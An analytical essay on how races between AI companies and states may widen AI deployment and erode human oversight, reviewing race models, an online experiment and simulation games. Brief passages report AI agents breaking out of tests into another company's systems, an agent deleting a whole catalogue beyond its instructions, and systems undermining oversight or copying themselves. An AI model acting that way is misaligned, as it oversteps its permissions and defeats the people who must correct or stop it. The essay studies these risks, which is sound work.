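# Competition and the Loss of Human Control over Widely Deployed AI

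## What losing control means, and the argument in five steps

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes software, answers customers' questions and helps doctors read scans, and people give it more of this work every year. Companies compete to sell the most capable systems. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers worry that this competition will lead each competitor to give AI systems more tasks, wider permissions and less supervision than it would choose without rivals, until people can no longer correct or stop the systems they depend on. Others reply that the danger itself makes competitors cautious, or that people learn to control AI by using it widely.

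Much of the debate concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval for each step. The main companies involved are the frontier developers, the few that build the most capable models at any given time.

### Knowing, correcting and stopping

Control over an AI system is the practical ability of the people responsible for it to know what it is doing, correct it, and stop it without consequences they cannot accept. For example, a hospital manager may have the legal right to switch off a diagnostic system but still lack control if no radiologists remain to take over the work. Oversight means monitoring, checking, approving and overriding what AI systems do in order to maintain control.

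Controlling a machine requires knowing when to turn it off as well as being able to do so. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article that is an early source for the whole argument. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his own body. Similarly, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Verma (2026) applies the point to current systems in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, writing that after AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, developers quickly tightened their containment, but the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind the agents' capabilities.

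Wiener's main claim was that a machine need not stay subject to the people who made it. He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build eventually, but they may understand it too late to act. Checkers programs of his day could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and people might not work out how a machine did its task until long after it had finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he brakes. The delay can also last months. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

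People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer know what it is doing, correct it or stop it. This can happen suddenly or gradually. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to delete old listings from her website, and it misreads the request and deletes the entire current catalogue while she is at lunch. This is a small, sudden loss of control, because the system acted outside its instructions and nobody stopped it in time. The loss can also be gradual. Suppose she lets an AI system order her stock. In the first month she checks every order. Two years later she approves the day's list with one click, and the employee who knew the suppliers has left. Nothing has gone wrong, and she still has full authority and approves every order, but she would not spot a bad one and could not run the shop for a week without the system.

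Gradual loss of control has no single moment that would alert people to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats it as the more likely kind. Some researchers fear a version that spans whole societies, which they call gradual disempowerment.

Official definitions of losing control differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, reserves the term for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject also sets aside "passive" loss of control, which comes from over-reliance, and concentrates on systems that actively undermine oversight. Neither of the shop owner's troubles would count as loss of control under this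 definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition because it isolates the catastrophic cases and lets emergency planners sort them by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a broader definition, which covers both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it, provided that there is no clear way to regain control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its definition does not address recovery. People halted the July 2026 incident, in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging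 Face, so it falls outside the definition that Bengio and colleagues use but comes much closer to meeting the panel's.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that talk of "loss of control" makes a company's failure to secure its own systems look like a technical mystery about models, and obscures ordinary corporate liability. This objection is strong against any definition that mentions only the AI system, but weaker against one that starts from the people responsible, because that definition leads directly to asking who they were and what they failed to do.

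### How much people entrust to AI

How hard AI is to control depends heavily on the scope of its deployment, meaning how much people entrust to it. Scope has four dimensions: the number of running systems, how long they work unsupervised, the permissions they hold, and the stakes of the setting. Bengio and colleagues similarly list the criticality of the setting, the system's access to resources and channels, and its permissions. They point out that an agent with access to cloud computing has openings to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The number of systems and the time they work unsupervised also belong on the list because they determine how much there is to check.

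No single figure can measure scope, as two extreme cases show. One is a chatbot with a billion users and no permissions, and the other is a single agent that can operate a power grid. A billion users is a realistic number, since UN News (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users of conversational AI across all products.

| Dimension | Chatbot with a billion users | One agent operating a power grid |
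|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Millions of conversations at once | One |
| Unsupervised work | One reply at a time | Round the clock |
| Permissions | None beyond showing text to the user | Switching lines and changing the output of power stations |
| Stakes | Mostly low, occasionally high, as with a question about a drug dose | Electricity for a whole region |

The chatbot has far more users, but a sudden loss of control over it is hard to imagine, because a person stands between every reply and any action in the world, and the company can withdraw the model. The main weakness is that the company can't fully know what the model is saying, since nobody can read all the conversations, and a fault in the model would appear in all of them. Control could also be lost gradually, even if the chatbot has no permission to act on its own, if users come to rely on its advice for decisions they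 once made themselves.

The grid agent is a single system, so a small team can watch it day and night. But a wrong switching decision may black out a region before the team reacts, and once the grid relies on the agent, turning it off is also dangerous. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses power grids as an example of where people may be unwilling to keep an easy way to deactivate AI, because having one would make the supply less reliable.

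The permissions AI agents hold and the stakes of their work largely determine how bad a sudden failure gets, while the number of agents and how long they work determine how much effort oversight takes. Control is hardest when all four grow together, with many agents working for long stretches with broad permissions in high-stakes settings.

### The five premises

Competition is a possible cause of that growth. A race is a contest in which each side gains from being first and can go faster by taking more risk. Both conditions are necessary. Two drug companies seeking the same patent gain from being first, but they are not in a race in this sense if a regulator requires identical trials from both, because neither can go faster by skipping them.

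The argument that racing leads to loss of control has five premises:

1. Rivals gain from being first.
2. They can gain speed by giving up safety.
3. Competition widens the scope of AI as well as hastening its development.
4. The need for oversight then grows faster than its supply.
5. Lost oversight is hard to regain.

If all five premises hold, competition makes loss of control more likely even though no competitor wants it. Premises 1 to 3 are about incentives. Premises 4 and 5 are about oversight and would also apply to a monopolist. Wiener's article is almost entirely about oversight. The owner of the bottle factory overproduces because he gave the machine a bad instruction, not because of pressure from a rival.

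Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a company following rigorous safety procedures is slower and risks losing out to one that does not, so even careful companies are drawn into the race. The AI industry's customers are also under pressure, because a firm that declines to automate falls behind, like a clothing maker with manual looms. This second pressure supports premise 3. A race among developers produces capable models, but those models are put in charge of things only when banks, hospitals or armies compete too. In war the pressure reinforces itself, because AI speeds up combat and faster combat makes commanders more reliant on AI. The paper describes people gradually becoming dependent on AI and eventually losing the skills they would need to take the work back.

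The paper was written for a wide audience, and much of its support is historical analogy. Ford, under pressure from imports, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing, racing Airbus, put a new flight-control system into service with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases are good evidence that competitors sometimes trade safety for speed, but much weaker evidence for premises 4 and 5. A jury held Ford liable and regulators grounded Boeing's aircraft, so society could still correct and stop the products, though it did so too late for the victims.

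The incentive premises are most open to dispute in the paper's military example. Leaders might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rational actors may then accept the 10 per cent risk. Whether they should depends on how much worse they consider the catastrophe than defeat. If C is the harm of the catastrophe and D is the harm of defeat, and we ignore the chance of losing the war even with more autonomous weapons, going ahead is the better bet only if 0.10 × C is less than 0.99 × D, so C must be less than about ten times D. Leaders who regard human extinction as a hundred times worse than defeat would hold back at the same odds.

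Versions of the argument are now common in policy debate. In September 2026, Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American rush to build AI that matches human experts at most cognitive tasks could set off a race to the bottom on safety. They also judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. This matters for premise 1 because one side can misjudge how hard the other is racing. Bengio and colleagues link competition to scope. They argue that the expectation of a lasting advantage from early adoption shapes decisions about deployment, and may lead the organisations that deploy AI to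 cut back on safeguards such as narrow permissions.

The argument can fail at any of its steps. Premise 1 weakens if rivals copy each other so quickly that coming second is only a small disadvantage. Premise 2 weakens if customers avoid unsafe products or if safety work also makes AI more useful. Premise 3 fails if buyers, whatever their competitors do, refuse to grant a system wide permissions until it has shown it can be trusted with them. Premise 4 assumes that oversight stays scarce, which may be wrong if AI systems can do much of the checking themselves. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 59 per cent. These figures are rough, because the premises hold to different degrees in different industries. They also do not give the overall probability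 of losing control, because a developer with no rivals could lose control too.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that the evidence so far makes severe loss of control only weakly plausible, and takes that as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would make it possible. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think catastrophic outcomes are implausible, while others think human extinction is a real possibility. They name three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems need the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Competition most directly affects the deployment environment, because people choose what to connect an AI system to and what to let it do.

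Premise 5 is important even though it comes last. Without it, competition would still cause accidents, but people would respond to each one by repairing the system, tightening the rules and continuing to use the technology, as they have with cars and aircraft.

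## Why rivals cut safety: the basic race model and an experiment

How much risk each side takes in a race depends on how close the race is, how much each side minds losing, and what the sides know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models all three factors in a few pages, and much of the later theoretical work on AI races extends or challenges this model.

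### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

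Suppose a team with capability 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.9, and its rival, with capability 1.2, chooses 0.5. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the weaker and less careful team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The losing team's precautions make no difference because it never finishes its AI.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Enmity is how much less a team values a rival's safe success than its own. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. In the military example from Hendrycks and colleagues, leaders who consider the catastrophe ten times as bad as defeat have an enmity of 0.1.

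Now suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the laggard would find it worthwhile to overtake. Call the leader's safety level s and the enmity e.

1. If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. Accepting defeat is therefore worth s × (1 − e) to the laggard.
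2. To win instead, the laggard must choose a safety level more than L below the leader's. Its chance of success, and so its expected value, is then just under s − L.
3. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − L is no more than s × (1 − e). This simplifies to s ≤ L / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety level to the smaller of 1 and L / e. The laggard stays close behind, so the leader can't add precautions without losing. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning neither team gains by changing its choice alone.

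With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. At enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader takes full precautions.

Both teams could do better by agreeing to be careful. With enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. If each added 0.4, the leader would still win, but with no risk, and the expected value would rise from 0.6 to 1 for the leader and from 0.3 to 0.5 for the laggard. But the laggard, now at 0.7, could lower its safety slightly, win, and get almost 0.7. Unless something holds it to the agreement, the laggard will do so, the leader will respond, and both will end up back at their original safety levels.

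The formula also implies that fear of disaster won't always be enough to keep teams careful. As the lead shrinks to zero, so does the leader's safety level, however small the enmity. Two exactly matched teams undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. Low enmity still reduces the average risk a lot, because it confines the danger to close races. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, two teams with enmity 0.1 face an average risk of about 5 per cent, compared with 42 per cent at enmity 1.

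Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which skipping precautions gains a team little, because risk in their model falls as skill becomes more important relative to risk-taking. When skill hardly matters, the model's only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

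The model assumes that safety slows development, so it can't be evidence that it does. The same is true of many later models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, assumes that safety reduces capability. These calculations don't apply to precautions that also make an AI system more useful.

### Why knowing your rival can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result comes from comparing teams that know everyone's capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even their own. The last case is possible, they point out, because a research group may know its budget and staff well and still have no idea how hard the problem is.

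Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance helps because a team that knows nothing can't tell when cutting safety would benefit it. Take two such teams with enmity 1, both at full safety. If one lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by only half a percentage point, because the cut matters only if the rival happens to be very slightly ahead. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and the cut then adds a percentage point of risk with no benefit. The gain and the added risk cancel out, so the team stays at full safety.

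A team that knows its own capability is low has more reason to cut safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, those with similar capabilities push each other to cut safety further. In this model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own, but knowing every team's capability isn't always worse than knowing only one's own. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that each know only their own capability face a 78 per cent risk, while two that know both face a 67 per cent risk.

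This is only a weak argument for secrecy, because the result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory.

In real races, a weaker team can get lucky with an idea or a training run. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model races in which a small lead makes winning more likely but not certain. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. In their model, when teams reveal their capabilities, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. When luck matters enough, the first effect is larger and openness makes the race safer.

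Secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms facing a common danger to keep to a slower pace. The 2013 result is therefore a poor reason to oppose transparency in general, though it is a reason to consider who learns what and when.

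### Do more rivals make it worse?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams increases the danger, both when teams know everything and when they know nothing. With full information, this happens because the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, which tends to shrink as more teams compete. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

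The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With capabilities from 0 to 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, used a model closer to an actual industry to study how the number of rivals affects risk. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

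They also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so while others are racing it may as well try to win. That could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and build it as fast as they can, but so could sincere disagreement about the risk, or plain self-interest.

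Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, they may put the extra resources into safety, so limiting computing power could make AGI more dangerous.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of players. In its model, one of the few race models directly about the scope of deployment, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, which for AI means how much the system may do independently. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk for everybody. A player who is stricter than the most reckless one therefore becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, and in equilibrium all players are equally lax. How strict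 they can jointly be depends only on the player who most wants to win.

In this model, having any rival makes things worse, but two players are the worst case, provided that the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe. With more players, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins. That chance is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N players, which is 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

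Firms in the 2026 model pay for safety out of a limited budget, whereas in the 2025 model the only downside of restrictions is lost competitive strength. I don't think either assumption is obviously right for frontier developers.

Competition authorities can't tell from theory alone whether a merger of two AI companies would make the race safer.

### Races with many rounds

Companies make a new decision about safety with every product, and they watch what their rivals do, but the models so far treat safety as a single decision. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in each of which a player develops its technology either safely or unsafely. Safe development costs something and moves the player one step forward. Unsafe development is free and moves it further, but exposes it to a personal disaster that wipes out its earnings. The probability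 of that disaster rises with the number of times the player chooses unsafe development. Players earn a small benefit every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize.

Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more, to see which strategies became common.

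In a short race, where the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on the speed of unsafe play and the maximum risk of disaster. Suppose unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast. If all players are unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if no disaster happens. As a group, they do better than if all played safe when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which means the risk must be below 33 per cent.

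Whether unsafe play spreads depends instead on how much it wins compared with safe play. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one, so against an even mix of rivals it wins three quarters of the prize on average. A safe player wins nothing against an unsafe rival and half the prize against a safe one, an average of one quarter. Unsafe play therefore wins three times as much, before counting its 1.5-fold speed advantage and the risk. It spreads if 3 × 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which is true for any risk below about 78 per cent.

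These two thresholds create three zones:

- **Below 33 per cent**, players choose unsafe development and are better off as a group for it.
- **Between 33 and 78 per cent**, they would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe development takes over anyway.
- **Above 78 per cent**, the danger is high enough that safe development wins without any outside pressure.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful in the middle zone, pointless in the top one and harmful in the bottom one. They reach the last conclusion by counting only the developers' gains and losses. A 30 per cent chance of disaster may be a good bet for the developers, but it would be a bad one for bystanders, who share the harm and get none of the prize.

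In a short race, copying the rival's last move doesn't shift the thresholds, although this strategy is known for sustaining cooperation in other repeated games. The prize is so close that players have too little to gain from future cooperation. In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the prize, and safe players and copiers take over at a risk of 60 per cent, a level at which unsafe players would dominate a short race. Under some conditions, players in long races are more cautious than is good for them. Believing that the finish line is near can therefore be dangerous even if the belief is false.

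### An experiment with real people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this game into an online experiment. They paired strangers, told each to act as a company in a technological race, and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

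The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing those points.

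The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict how often they did so.

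The maximum risk may have made so little difference because, under the rules of the game, a little unsafe play raised expected earnings in every group. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright, and even in the 90 per cent group the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so the expected earnings are about 99 points.

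Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. Unsafe play was more common there, at 64 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that account for how each race had unfolded. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent group were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

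The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they didn't predict. The regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival did. In the simpler regressions, their odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, equivalent to a rise from a 50 per cent chance to a 70 per cent chance. The pattern is weaker in the type of statistical model the researchers had preregistered, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

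The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After rounds in which both players had been safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this association was significant in only one of the two full regressions, and only barely (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 in the other). After a player's own Unsafe move, being behind tended to go with less Unsafe play. These are correlations, and the researchers warn against reading them as the effect of one round on the next.

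Any effect of being behind could have another explanation. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more points each round. Players who had given up on winning would therefore make the same choices as players desperate to catch up.

That feature makes the experiment a poor guide to catastrophes that everyone shares. A reckless player could ruin only his or her own winnings, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the loser suffers from the winner's disaster too. People might be more careful when recklessness could hurt others, or less careful because they bear only part of the harm, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Models of rivalry between states suggest that the details matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a state that is behind waits to catch up before using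 a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderate or the state is not very capable.

The experiment also had no group of people who developed the technology alone, so it can't show that competition itself made anyone less safe. It does offer some evidence that people in a race respond to each other's recklessness, as the ratchet in the 2013 model requires.

### Role-playing the race

Simulation games can be much more realistic than a choice between two buttons. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies. They negotiate, spy on each other and invest in research on the way to AI that transforms society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

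When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until the end of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Some games included an earlier pause, before the most advanced systems were within reach, and those games often ended better.

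The refusal to delay is striking because many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. But it proves very little about real companies. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and who had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They gave the teams victory conditions and deliberately made progress fast. The game also ends after an afternoon. Unlike a real chief executive, who has to live in the world afterwards, a player who delays on the last turn gives up the win and never sees the years of safety that the delay might have brought.

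## Whether the danger itself makes rivals slow down

Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model builds AI as soon as it can and decides only how careful to be. Real companies and governments can also wait. If a disaster would ruin everyone, including whoever caused it, they might all wait if the danger were large enough, much as fear of retaliation has helped keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. Economists who have modelled this disagree about whether rivals would wait, mostly because they assume different things about what happens when one side does.

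### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose two companies can each deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100, but deploying carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster in which each company loses 1,000, whichever of them caused it. The winner keeps the prize only if there is no disaster, so deploying first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000, or −230. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −300, because the company that waits faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. If both wait, each gets 0.

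| Expected value to one company | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | 40 | −230 | −2,930 |
| It waits and the rival deploys | −30 | −300 | −3,000 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival is certain to deploy, deploying first is better for the company by exactly 70, however harmful a disaster would be. But if the rival will wait for as long as the company does, waiting is worth 0, so deploying is better only if 0.3 times the harm from a disaster is less than 70, which means the harm must be below about 233.

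In practice, companies are unsure what their rivals will do, so the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, waiting is worth −270 and deploying −230, so the company should deploy. If the loss would be 10,000, waiting is worth −2,700 and deploying −2,930, so it should wait. To justify deploying first, the company must be at least 77 per cent sure in the first case, and 98 per cent sure in the second, that its rival will deploy if it doesn't.

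### If the rival will deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyses a race in which waiting means letting the rival deploy. The harm from a disaster then does not affect the decision, as in the example and in Dziuda's account of why firms race at a loss. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Companies may therefore deploy at an expected loss. Suppose that deploying in the example also costs 7. A company would then rather deploy than let its rival do so if the prize is worth more than 10, because 0.7 × 10 covers the cost. But the prize would have to be worth about 439 for deploying to be better than nobody deploying. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 2,000 instead of 1,000, the lower figure stays at 10 and the upper one rises to 867. A worse disaster doesn't make the companies more cautious,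 and it widens the range of prizes for which they deploy at a loss.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting offers protection that it doesn't offer in Tan's AI race. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive if the other side fears retaliation. Waiting is then worth about 0, as in the bottom row of the table, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike.

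The cancellation is exact only if both companies are equally dangerous. A company that puts its own risk at 30 per cent and its rival's at 40 per cent expects to lose 400 by waiting, so its advantage from deploying first rises from 70 to 170. If the loss from a disaster is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the advantage rises to 1,070, so the worse such a company thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to deploy first. Tan thinks this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies say they must stay at the frontier to keep AI safe. But if the loss is 1,000 and the company puts its rival's risk at only 20 per cent, it expects to lose 200 by waiting and 230 by deploying, so it should let the rival go first.

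Tan suggests two ways to change the incentives:

- **Liability.** A company would have to post collateral before deploying, and would forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the company as cautious as a planner who counts both sides' losses, the collateral would have to be twice what a disaster costs each side, which Tan concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe. Smaller amounts would still help.
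- **Sharing the prize.** With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of the winnings to remove the incentive to deploy too early.

Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident wouldn't slow the race by itself, because it would only show that disasters are worse than companies had thought. This prediction assumes that the rival will deploy regardless. The company that was 90 per cent sure its rival would deploy would change its mind about deploying if an accident convinced it that the loss from a disaster is 10,000 rather than 1,000.

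The model also leaves out the main benefit of waiting. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer as safety research continues, but works out when companies deploy by comparing deploying now with letting the rival deploy at the same moment, so extra time can't help anyone in the model. The cancellation effect is a sound conclusion about a race in which waiting is hopeless, but it gives no reason to think the real race is like that.

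### If the rival might hold back too

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them will develop AGI whatever pace they choose. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either country accelerates, both face expected harm from the added danger.

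Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, so the first-mover advantage is 80. Suppose also that accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. The table shows one country's expected payoff if the shared harm is 10 or 40.

| One country's choice | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, and the rival is careful | 60 | 60 |
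| Accelerates, and the rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| Careful, and the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerates, and the rival accelerates | 50 | 20 |

With a shared loss of 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. With a loss of 40, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. The threshold is 24, the 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of 80. Above it, the race is a coordination game in which mutual caution is an equilibrium.

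But mutual acceleration is an equilibrium too, however large the cost. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost anyway, so it cancels out, as in Tan's model. Accelerating is then worth 20, compared with −4 for staying careful. Tan says the two papers differ because Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan describes a race already under way. In both papers, a country should accelerate if it is sure that its rival will.

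Large dangers therefore slow rivals down only if both countries believe in them. Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries agree about the risks, but acknowledge that real countries may not. If one government puts the shared harm at 10, it will accelerate whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the harm at 40, and knows the first government's estimate, will then accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared understanding of the risks and ways to verify each other's conduct.

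They also assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If it does, the expected harm no longer cancels out completely. In the example, a country gains 24 by joining a rival that is already accelerating, so it would stay careful if joining increased the expected harm by more than 24. It seems plausible that a second country would add to the danger of losing control, because two hurried AI projects can each go wrong separately.

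In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to maintain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Believing that AGI is close makes restraint harder, as in Han and colleagues' short races.

Rivals may also have options other than racing and restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the single-round version, both do so, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

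### If rivals can watch and respond

Companies can slow down for a few months, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time.

In the model, a safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate can rise as the leading firm gets further above the threshold, and the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the firm's capability. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

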